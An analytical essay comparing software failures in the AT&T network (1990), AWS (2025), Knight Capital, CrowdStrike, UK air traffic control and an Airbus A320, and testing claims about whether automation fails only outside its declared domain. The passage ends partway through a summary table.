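In mid-December 1989, AT&T installed new software that changed the last step of a switch's recovery. Larry Seese, the company's director of technology development, described the change in the trade magazine *Telephony*, in an article reprinted in Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990*. Under the old procedure, the recovering switch sent a message that it was working again, and its neighbours double-checked. Under the new one, it started sending call attempts, and a neighbour updated its map when the first one arrived. This was faster, and it was part of an update meant to make the network more robust by giving switches quicker access to a backup signalling network.

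### Two messages in a hundredth of a second

The new program left a processor vulnerable for several seconds while it updated its map. If two call attempts from the recovering switch arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, the processor damaged some of its own data.

The well-known explanation, a misplaced "break" statement in the C programming language, did not come from AT&T's report. Leonard (1990), in *problems/risks due to programming language, stories requested*, quotes an email about it dated 19 January, four days after the collapse, which had lost the names of its earlier senders. The most detailed version is by Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper. In simplified form, his pseudocode runs:

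```
while messages are waiting:
    copy the next message
    switch (type of message):
        case call attempt:
            if the sender is marked out of service:
                if the write buffer is empty:
                    send "in service" to the status map
                else:
                    break      (leaves the whole switch block)
            process the message; set pointers to its optional data
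            break
    work on the optional data
```

When the first call attempt arrives, the buffer is empty, so the program updates the map and processes the message. If the second arrives before the program has finished with the first, the buffer is not empty and the program reaches the first "break". The programmer apparently meant this to exit only the "if" block, so that the program would go on to process the message. In C, however, "break" exits the enclosing "switch" block (a C construct, unrelated to telephone switches). The program therefore skips setting the pointers, goes straight to the optional data and overwrites information it still needs.

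The exact code remains uncertain. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, an undated note about a software-testing tool, puts the "break" in the other branch of the "if". Both versions contain the same mistake, and both fit AT&T's description of closely timed messages and damaged data. This was both a coding fault and a race condition, in the terms used for the lift.

Programmers disagreed about whether to blame C. Wolfe (1990), in *problems/risks due to programming language*, argued that C requires a "break" at the end of every normal switch case, so programmers use a risky instruction out of habit. He was replying to someone who had pointed out that the equivalent instruction in Ada would have exited the whole loop, which was little better.

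The TCAT note claims that testers would very likely have found the mistake if they had run every branch of the code at least once. This is plausible, because the faulty branch did the wrong thing whenever it ran. But as the note concedes, testers would also have had to notice the damage. They would have needed to create the unusual state too, with a neighbour returning to service and a second message arriving while the first was still being processed.

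### How the resets spread

The table follows two switches. The length of the reset and the gap between messages come from AT&T, and the other times are illustrative.

| Time | Switch A (New York) | Switch B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Finds a hardware problem, asks for no new calls and resets | Marks A as out of service |
| 5 s | Resumes work and sends a call attempt | Starts updating its map |
| 5.005 s | Sends a second call attempt | Damages its data; the first processor shuts down and the spare takes over |
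| 6 s | Sends another closely spaced pair | The spare fails in the same way; B announces that it is out of service |
| 6 s onwards | Marks B as out of service | Resets |
| 11 s | Receives B's first call attempt and starts updating its map | Resumes work and sends call attempts |
| 11.005 s | Damages its data if a second attempt arrives this soon | Sends a second call attempt |

B's spare processor gave no protection because it ran the same program, as the backup on Ariane 5 did. When B recovered, it also sent call attempts to its other neighbours, so each of them could fail too.

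None of these steps was dangerous by itself. A reset lasted a few seconds, and the network could route calls around one missing switch. Shutting down a processor with damaged data was sensible. Seese said that switch B shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem, but it spread the problem when it returned to service.

Whether such a disturbance grows or dies out depends on how many new failures each recovery causes. If a recovering switch is in contact with n others, and each has a probability p of failing as a result, the average number of new failures is

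R = n × p.

Suppose a recovering switch signals 100 others. If it has a 2% chance of disabling each one, each recovery disables two more switches on average and the disturbance grows. If the chance is 0.5%, each recovery disables half a switch on average and the disturbance dies out. Sterling reports in *Crashing The System* that New York's recovery at first brought down only three switches, in Atlanta, St. Louis and Detroit, and that the chain reaction took about ten minutes to cripple the network.

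The value of p depends on traffic. If call attempts arrive from a recovering switch at a rate of r per second, the chance that another follows within a hundredth of a second is roughly 0.01 × r. As switches dropped out, the remaining ones carried more calls, so attempts this close together became more common.

### Extent and repair

AT&T engineers first tried their standard procedures, which had always worked before. When these failed, they inferred what they could from the pattern of error messages and suspended signalling traffic on the backup links. This reduced the number of messages reaching the vulnerable processors, and the network was stable by 11:30 p.m. On Tuesday, AT&T replaced the update, which was meant to give switches faster access to the backup links, with the previous program. Engineers later found the flaw and reproduced the failure in a laboratory.

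The most complete figures come from AT&T's answers to employees' questions, which appear in an online discussion by Tamkin, Donaldson and colleagues (1990). The network handled 148 million calls that day and completed 83 million, or 56%. On a typical business day it handled 110 million and completed 80 to 85 million, since some calls always meet a busy signal or a caller who hangs up. That left 65 million calls uncompleted, compared with the usual 25 to 30 million. Burke gives more than 50 million blocked calls and Sterling about 70 million, but neither explains how the calls were counted. AT&T's report also describes the day's calling volume as lower than on a normal Monday, so redialling probably explains the high total.

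Accounts also differ on two other points:

- **The first reset.** AT&T attributes it to a hardware problem. Burke, and *Time* magazine's *Ghost in The Machine* (1990), attribute it to a real or apparent overload. Seese called the message that New York sent to its neighbours a "congestion signal", which may be how the overload story began.
- **The number of switches with the fault.** Seese said that all 114 had the new software. Sterling writes that 34 were still running an older system and saved the network from complete collapse, but he also writes that every 4ESS received the faulty update. AT&T was in a better position to know.

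The collapse happened on a public holiday, which limited the damage. Even so, businesses reported tens of millions of dollars in lost sales, and one telemarketing company sent about 800 people home (Sims, 1990, *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*).

Callers had a backup in the networks of MCI and US Sprint, which had a different design. Both companies also used the new signalling technology, but Sims (1990) reported in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* that they had no network problems. An AT&T customer could reach MCI by dialling 10222 before the number, but AT&T's operators at first refused to tell callers this.

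### Was the network within its limits?

AT&T's switches failed while doing the job they were built to do. Traffic was ordinary, and the recovery routine existed to deal with minor hardware problems. Nobody had exceeded a limit, documented or not, so the case contradicts the claim that engineered automation fails only outside its declared domain.

AT&T's argument that it could not have predicted the "unique combination of events" is too generous to its testing. The code that failed existed to handle a switch returning to service, and two calls a hundredth of a second apart are ordinary in a busy network. Even so, the program had run for about a month, including the Christmas peak, without a major problem.

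AT&T's operators saw within moments that something was wrong, because warnings spread across the wall of screens in their control centre. They did not know the cause, and each switch, viewed individually, appeared to be doing a routine reset.

The collapse also counts against the more careful claim that well-engineered automation stops predictably when something goes wrong. AT&T followed demanding standards. *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (Kuhn, 1997) reports that AT&T expected each switch to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years. Each processor stopped as designed after damaging its data, but the design did not account for many processors stopping and restarting in response to one another.

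### Recovery code as a source of failure

Kuhn, a computer scientist at NIST, studied the large telephone outages that American companies reported between April 1992 and March 1994. He attributed 44 of them to software errors, and 31 of those occurred in recovery mode. Switches spend little time recovering, so their recovery code must have failed far more often per hour of use than the rest of their software. One likely reason is that recovery code rarely runs in ordinary operation, so mistakes in it can survive longer.

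Kuhn's data are also the best argument for keeping automatic recovery. About half of the software in a telephone switch detects and corrects errors. Software errors caused 14% of the outages but only 2% of the downtime, measured as customers multiplied by minutes, and the network was available more than 99.999% of the time. Kuhn concluded that automatic recovery was worth the added complexity. He also credited people, who could reroute traffic and change a switch's software while it was running.

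### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

A failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, followed a similar course 35 years later. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025), it began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in the company's Northern Virginia region.

Programs find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. Because the machines change constantly, AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines to use. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect from separate groups of data centres. The failure was a race between two of them:

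1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began applying it, but met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor started a routine clean-up of plans much older than its own, and deleted the one that was now in use.

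DynamoDB's name then led to no machines. The deletion also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Like the completion flag on the Therac-25, the one-time check recorded something that could stop being true before the program relied on it.

Engineers identified the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., mostly because of problems during the recovery. The system that manages AWS's physical servers must renew a "lease" on each one every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. Many leases had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them all, and the work took so long that renewals timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. From 4:14 a.m., engineers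 limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues.

Customers could then start new servers, but a backlog delayed the servers' network settings. Automatic health checks tested servers that were not yet connected, marked them as faulty and took working equipment out of service. Engineers had to switch off this automatic response at 9:36 a.m.

heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours and that the failure also disrupted Amazon's own video and music streaming.

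### What 35 years had changed

The clearest improvement was that most of the AWS failure stayed in one region, whereas AT&T's fault reached the whole country. Servers already running in that region kept working, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables elsewhere could still use them. However, for over an hour, some users of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region because Redshift relied on a sign-in service in Northern Virginia. AWS's customer support system switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because one of its components was returning invalid answers. Its designers had planned for a component that failed to respond, but not for this. According to InfoQ (2025), the outage set off discussions about using several regions and about leaving the public cloud altogether.

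Companies now also explain such failures more openly. AT&T published a technical report within two weeks of the collapse, but the programming error became known through forwarded emails. AWS commits to publishing a summary after any failure that has broad and significant effects on customers.

Race conditions still passed testing, and duplicate programs still offered little protection against them. AT&T's spare processors shared the fault, but at AWS redundancy helped cause the failure, because the race required at least two Enactors and AWS was running them at the same time for resilience. The AT&T failure spread as each switch repeated the same programming error, while the AWS race happened once and the later trouble came from dependent systems and their backlogs.

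Engineers ended both episodes by reducing the load on the recovering systems. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised new tests for the lease-recovery process, which its existing large-scale tests had not adequately covered.

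## Knight Capital (2012) and CrowdStrike (2024): failures set off by routine updates

AT&T's update ran for a month before its fault showed. Routine updates at the stockbroker Knight Capital in 2012 and the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 caused failures on their first day of use. In both cases, the update triggered a fault already present in older code.

### Knight's router and the code it no longer used

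Knight handled about 10% of trading in shares listed in the United States. The main account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

A program called SMARS sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. For each "parent" order it received, such as an instruction to buy 1,000 shares, it sent out one or more smaller "child" orders, depending on how many shares were available.

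SMARS once had a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares as exchanges filled the child orders, and Power Peg stopped when the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the dead code on its servers, still "present and callable" according to the SEC. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS so that another application could use it. This disabled the counter for Power Peg, and nobody retested the old function.

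In July 2012, Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace an old function called Power Peg. The yes-or-no flag that had once activated Power Peg would now activate the new code. This was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from every server.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

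### One order on two servers

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares and each child order buys 100. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow the SEC's account.

| Step | Updated server | Missed server |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrives with the flag set to "yes" | Runs the new code | Runs Power Peg |
| First child order | Buys 100 shares | Buys 100 shares |
| Tenth child order | Completes the purchase and stops | Completes the purchase, but Power Peg has no working counter |
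| Afterwards | Does nothing more | Keeps buying, 100 shares at a time |

Another part of Knight's system recognised that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

On 1 August, 212 parent orders went through the defective code and produced more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 per order. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors were also affected, as the price of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

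### Warnings and a rollback

Knight had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were triggered by orders for trading before the opening, which were affected by the same botched installation. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

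When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not linked to the program that sent the orders. The monitoring tool did not display limits or raise alerts, and it lagged in heavy trading. Knight's cap on order prices did not cover orders received before the opening, including these 212. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

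Knight made things worse when it tried to repair the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Reverting to the last working version is a standard remedy, which AT&T had also used. But the old version was safe only when the flag was not set, because the flag activated Power Peg, and orders were still arriving with it set.

In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets. In the settlement order, the SEC also criticised Knight's response to earlier errors. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight changed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

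### CrowdStrike's missing value

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. The company occasionally releases a new version of the sensor's code, and much more often it sends small files, called Rapid Response Content, that describe suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. Falcon also contains learned models, but CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes Rapid Response Content as separate from them. Engineers write its matching rules, so the outage was a failure of specified software.

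Version 7.11 of CrowdStrike's sensor, released in February 2024, could detect attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. Engineers described each attack by filling in a template. The template had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, an entry that accepts anything, because the sensor then did not need to look up the 21st value. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in that field. The company then ran a stress test and released four sets of rules in March and April without exposing the fault. Microsoft's certification of the sensor could not have covered later files, because the tests used the files current at the time.

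On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more sets of rules, one of which had a specific entry in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked the file first, but it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it approved the file. The failure then took four steps:

1. Windows notified the sensor of activity involving a named pipe.
2. The sensor prepared a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each value.
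3. To find the 21st value, it read whatever lay in memory just after the list and treated it as another address.
4. It checked only that this address was not zero, then tried to read from it. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash. Within a week, CrowdStrike added that check and a second one, run when the sensor is built, to confirm that the number of fields matches the number of values.

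According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

### Why the computers could not restart

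Part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe the whole computer and resist attackers who try to disable it. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", so a crash there stops the whole machine.

The sensor also loads early in start-up so that it can catch malicious software that does the same. The faulty file was on the computer's disk, so after a restart the sensor read it again and the computer crashed again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* calls these "reboot loops". Withdrawing the file from distribution did not delete it from machines that had already received it.

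GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reported that the fix was to start each machine in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the file. People had to do this by hand until CrowdStrike introduced an automated method on 22 July. By 29 July, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the transcript of a September 2024 hearing, lists grounded flights, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency telephone lines among the effects. One member cited an estimate by Parametrix, an insurance company, that the outage cost $5.4 billion.

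### Old faults and new triggers

Both updates exposed faults that already existed. Power Peg had lacked a working counter since 2005, and the Falcon sensor had supplied one value too few since February 2024. These faults did no harm as long as Knight left the flag off and CrowdStrike put wildcards in the 21st field. The updates changed the operational profile, so inputs in the failure region went from never occurring to occurring all the time. Power Peg's seven years without trouble were therefore not evidence that it was safe, because nobody had been running it.

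The two companies made opposite mistakes in distributing their updates. Knight's update was incomplete, and the failure would not have happened if all eight servers had received the new code. CrowdStrike sent its update to every customer at once. The crashes were immediate, so a trial on a few hundred machines would probably have exposed the fault. Knight installed its code in stages, but this gave little protection, probably because the orders that used the flag did not arrive until 1 August.

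The CrowdStrike failure was also easier to recognize than Knight's, because anyone could see that a computer had crashed. At Knight, each child order was a valid order to buy or sell shares, and only the total was wrong. Staff noticed the total but could not quickly tell where it came from, much as the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators noticed a discrepancy without finding its cause.

Neither case is strong evidence against the more careful claim, because both companies fell short of good safety practice. Knight had no written procedures for installing code in SMARS. CrowdStrike tested its sensor code extensively and released it in stages, but did not do the same for its content files. According to Representative Eric Swalwell, the security firm Symantec crashed Windows computers with a faulty update in 2007, then started releasing updates gradually and built a way to undo them automatically.

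### Does an update take a system outside its domain?

In both cases, the market or the computers were in normal use when the maintainers made a change. A defender of the claim can reply that an update is a departure from the operating domain, because engineers have evidence about the old system and the update turns it into a slightly different one. This limit would also be clear, since maintainers know when they make a change.

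Content updates were part of ordinary operation for computers running CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor. Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president, told the House hearing that the company released 10 to 12 of them every day, and its preliminary review described the one on 19 July as "part of regular operations". If every update took a computer outside its ordinary operating conditions, a computer running Falcon would leave them about every two hours. The updates are also part of what customers pay for. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the sensor's code, but they could not delay content files in this way, so a customer who stayed behind could still receive the faulty file if the sensor was version 7.11 or later.

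Meyers also said that CrowdStrike began treating content updates as code after the outage, and that it had not done so before because they were "strictly configuration information". The rule counts only limits documented before the failure, so the new classification does not put the file outside the domain.

CrowdStrike's own analysis counts against a narrower defence, that the sensor worked and the file was bad. The file matched the template's definition, which had 21 fields, and the company corrected the sensor so that it supplied 21 values, which makes this a coding fault. CrowdStrike had also said that the part of the sensor that reads these files was designed to cope with problematic content. The defence appears in the trade site SecurityWeek, which wrote that the cause was "not the driver per se" but the content passed to it. Meyers's written statement similarly described a configuration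 with an extra input that the sensor had no rule for.

The reply is more convincing for Knight, which owned and maintained SMARS. The server that missed the update ran old code on orders meant for new code, a combination nobody had intended or tested, much like the Ariane 4 guidance unit on an Ariane 5 flight path. If SMARS's domain required a correct installation, that server was outside it. But Knight's staff thought all eight servers were up to date, so they could not have known that one was outside the domain. The claim that people know the boundary and can tell when a system has crossed it still fails.

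Owners cannot stay safe by refusing updates either. Meyers warned that customers who delay content updates go without the latest information about threats. It is more useful for maintainers to treat an update as a time of higher risk and prepare for it. The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented Knight's losses. CrowdStrike now sends content files to its own computers first, then to customers who volunteer to get them early, and then to the rest, who can choose to wait longer. This should catch a fault that crashes computers immediately, but could miss a slower one like AT&T's.

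## Valid but rare conditions: UK flight plans (2023) and the Airbus A320 (2025)

The Knight and CrowdStrike failures happened on the day of an update. NATS, which runs air traffic control over the UK, was not updating its systems on 28 August 2023 when one valid flight plan stopped the automatic processing of all the others. In October 2025, an Airbus A320 cruising in smooth air pitched nose-down without any command from its pilots. The mechanism of the UK failure is well established, but the cause of the A320's movement is not.

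An independent panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, wrote the main account of the UK failure, the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

### From a filed plan to a UK route

Before a flight through controlled airspace, the airline files a plan that gives the aircraft's type, speed and route. For the route, the plan lists air routes and waypoints, which are named positions on the map. Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, converts the plan to a standard format and adds waypoints along the route. The converted file contains both the airline's original plan and the longer list of waypoints.

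At NATS, a program called FPRSA-R finds the part of a flight's route that lies in UK airspace and passes it on for display to controllers. At 08:32 on 28 August, it received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris Orly that complied fully with international rules.

The toy route below has the same features as the real one.

| Full list, with Eurocontrol's additions | Filed plan |
|---|---|
| ALPHA, the departure point | ALPHA |
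| ROSE, in America | ROSE |
| GATE, where the flight enters UK airspace | GATE |
| PIER, where it leaves UK airspace | – |
| MIST, in France | – |
| ROSE, also in France | – |
| OMEGA, the destination | OMEGA |

In its preliminary report, NATS (2023) described the search, which would run as follows on this route:

1. The program finds the entry and exit points, GATE and PIER, in the full list.
2. It searches the filed plan from the beginning for GATE, and finds it in third place.
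3. It searches the filed plan backwards from the end for PIER. This is missing, which the rules allow.
4. It takes the next waypoint after the exit, MIST, and searches again. This is missing too.
5. It takes the next one, the French ROSE. The filed plan contains a ROSE in second place, so the program accepts it, although this is the American one.
6. The UK part of the route now starts in third place and ends in second place. The program cannot extract a route that leaves the UK before entering it, so it raises an exception.

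In the real plan, the duplicated name was DVL, which stood for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, about 4,000 nautical miles apart.

The failure needed an unusual combination of features. If the French waypoint had been called LILY, the program would not have found it in the filed plan and would have moved on to OMEGA, which would have worked. If the airline had also listed the French ROSE, the backward search would have reached it before the American one. If it had listed PIER, the search would have ended at step 3. In its final report, NATS identified six such features and concluded that the plan would have gone through if any one of them had been absent. The same flight had operated before, but its exact track varied from day to day.

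### Why the program did not reject one plan

FPRSA-R responded to the exception by disconnecting itself and entering maintenance mode, so that it could not send wrong data to controllers. The backup then took over, received the same plan and did the same. Both systems stopped within 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. They had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran identical software, as the guidance units on Ariane 5 did.

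A person sorting the plans by hand would have put the strange one aside and carried on. NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, gave the panel several reasons why the program could not do this:

- The exception stopped the program before it could finish the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue and sent it to staff.
- The program could not tell whether one plan was at fault or many.
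- Later messages can amend earlier ones, so losing a plan could corrupt the updates that followed.

The panel disagreed and concluded that the design should have isolated the plan, for example by quarantining it. A NATS test in June 2024 strengthened this view by showing that the original 2018 version of FPRSA-R would have sent the plan to staff and kept processing the others. That version had the same flaw in its search, but it also had a separate check for nonsensical results, which NATS had not known about. The supplier left this check out when it largely rewrote the program in 2021 to support a change in how aircraft use Scottish airspace. The difficulties that NATS described were therefore features of the 2021 program.

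The backup's behaviour is harder to excuse. It was mainly there to cover hardware failures, and NATS told the panel that developing and checking a different program for it would be expensive. But even with the same software, the backup could have been more useful if the design had kept it from receiving a plan that had just stopped the primary system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this.

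### The plan that kept coming back

Restarting FPRSA-R did not help, even though it and the message switch that supplied it with plans were both working as designed. The switch removed a plan from its queue only after FPRSA-R confirmed receipt, which FPRSA-R could not do in maintenance mode. Each time the connection returned, the switch therefore sent the same plan and FPRSA-R stopped again.

NATS did not call Frequentis Comsoft until more than four hours after the failure. The supplier estimated that it found a remedy within 30 minutes. The remedy was to move the plan into a separate queue, which its engineers could do before they understood what was wrong with the plan. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

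Meanwhile, NATS staff had been entering plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 that FPRSA-R handled at a typical busy time. NATS also had four hours of processed plans in storage, but these became less accurate as flights changed their routes and speeds. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, reduced the limit to 30 an hour by 13:00, and lifted the last restriction at 18:03.

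The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The failure happened on a public holiday, and some people did not get home until the following weekend. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

### Fifteen million plans without a stoppage

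FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without losing both systems. That is an excellent record per plan, but at NATS's volume, one stoppage in 15 million plans means about one every five years. Only the plans processed since the program was rewritten in 2021 are evidence about the version that failed.

NATS had inferred from this record that nobody had filed a plan with these features before. That inference doesn't hold for the years before the rewrite, because the 2018 version would have passed such a plan to staff and kept running.

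More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share an abbreviation with another, and NATS had foreseen the problem. The design document it gave its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, covered duplicate names, and the missing code would have ignored any that came before the flight entered UK airspace. Frequentis Comsoft said that the coding was more complex than expected and that this logic was missed. Both companies argued that testing could not reasonably have identified the combination in advance. NATS's tests used large volumes of historical and simulated plans, and nobody can test every possible route. But testers could have found the fault without predicting the flight from Los Angeles, by checking this one rule with an invented route like the one above.

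This makes the failure a coding fault, although NATS noted that it had not turned every step in its document into a formal requirement. The plan was valid, and FPRSA-R was meant to process such plans, so the case contradicts the claim that engineered automation fails only outside its declared domain.

The 2023 failure partly supports the more careful claim that well-engineered automation stops predictably when it cannot continue. FPRSA-R detected an impossible route, stopped and raised an alarm, and NATS reported no resulting safety incident. Stopping was much safer for an air traffic system than for a rocket in flight. The weakness was that one plan the system could not interpret kept it from processing thousands that it could. Regulators had paid little attention to this risk. The CAA chose not to audit changes to FPRSA-R, partly because it judged that a failure would have little effect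 on safety. The panel recommended that the CAA also consider the effect on the number of flights.

### The JetBlue flight of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in clear weather when its nose dropped. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is leading the investigation, reports that the aircraft lost about 100 feet (account reproduced by the independent search site NTSB Reports, 2025). Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

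The autopilot stayed on throughout. The movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA.

The suspected cause was an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which turns commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. The elevators, on the tail, tilt the nose up or down. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that maintenance technicians had traced the descent to a malfunction in ELAC 2. The BEA thought the descent probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another.

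On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls", as Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* reported. The same day, EASA (2025) issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace one version of the computer, ELAC B L104, with version L103+ before the aircraft's next flight. The directive allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could do the work. EASA warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

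The order affected more than 6,000 aircraft, according to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?*. About two-thirds of them had to go back to earlier software, which took around two hours, and hundreds more might need new hardware, according to *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα* on the Greek news site reporter.gr. The US regulator, the FAA, issued a matching order, which it published in January 2026 as *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes*.

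### How radiation could move an elevator

A fast-moving particle that strikes a chip can change one of the binary digits in a stored number. If a program stores the number 5 in 16 binary digits and a particle flips the second digit from the left, the stored number becomes 16,389. The program has followed its instructions correctly but now has a wrong value.

Software can protect against data corrupted by radiation, for example by comparing copies of a value or ignoring a change too sudden to be real. Going back to the earlier version would not reduce the radiation, so the remedy suggests that the L104 software handled corrupted data less well than that version. The NTSB's description of Airbus's concern as one about "ELAC software design" is consistent with this, but none of the regulators' orders explains what changed between the versions.

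AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 covered computer errors caused by particles but not mistakes in the program. If Airbus is right, the A320 failure required both a particle that corrupted the data and a design that let the corrupted data reach the elevators.

### What remains unproven

Airbus said that radiation could corrupt data, but nobody has published evidence that it did so on Flight 1230. The NTSB's preliminary report, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* dates to 29 January 2026, does not mention radiation and calls the software design only "a possible contributing factor". Investigators had the ELACs examined at the manufacturer, Thales, and sent other components to their makers, so they were not looking only at the software.

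In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026) replaced the emergency directive. It kept the ban on L104 and allowed other approved versions besides L103+. EASA still described Airbus's assessment as preliminary and the ELAC's malfunction as a possible contributing factor, and it did not mention radiation either.

The source of any radiation is also in some doubt. According to RadarOnline's *Airliner Attacked From Outer Space* (2026), Clive Dyer, a radiation expert at the University of Surrey, thought the sun's radiation would have been too weak and suspected cosmic rays from a distant exploding star. This tabloid article also claims the aircraft fell thousands of feet, so it is weak evidence even of what Dyer thinks.

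Responsibility is similarly unclear. Thales said that its computer met Airbus's specifications and that it was not responsible for the software. Without knowing what the specification required and what the software did, outsiders cannot tell whether the fault was in the code or the specification.

### A rare input and a physical disturbance

In the UK failure, FPRSA-R stopped every time it received the same plan, which made restarts useless but let engineers find the plan and later test old software against it. A particle strike, by contrast, happens by chance, and the corrupted value may disappear when the computer next overwrites it. JetBlue could fly the same aircraft on the same route for years without the movement recurring, so investigators may have to infer the cause from recorded data and laboratory tests.

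Duplicate equipment could not help with the UK flight plan, but a second ELAC should help against particle strikes, even if it runs the same software, because particles normally strike one computer at a time. On Flight 1230, that protection was at best incomplete, because the nose dropped before the autopilot corrected it.

An airliner has to tolerate the radiation at its cruising height, just as FPRSA-R had to accept any valid plan. EASA treated the problem this way, ordering airlines to change the computers rather than avoid flying when the sun was active. If radiation was the trigger, the A320 failed in ordinary use, and its crew could not have predicted it. If the cause was a broken part in ELAC 2, the incident would be an ordinary hardware failure and little evidence about software.

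Returning the A320 to earlier software was a sensible precaution while the cause remained uncertain, because airlines had already flown the same type of aircraft with it. NATS could not have gone back as easily, because it had commissioned the 2021 rewrite for an airspace change that the 2018 version did not support.

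## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares fourteen of the failures in chronological order. A limit counts as written down only if somebody had published or documented it before the failure. A warning counts as usable only if it reached operators in time and with enough information for them to act.

| Case | Inside the declared domain? | Limit written down? | Usable warning? | Did redundancy help? | Class |
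|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 (1986–87) | Yes | No | No | Little; software had replaced many interlocks | Coding faults |
| AT&T (1990) | Yes | No | No | No | Coding fault |
| Patriot (1991) | Arguable | No | No | None reported | Hidden limit |
| Ariane 5 (1996) | Yes, for the launcher | No | No | No | Hidden limit, plus a faulty specification |
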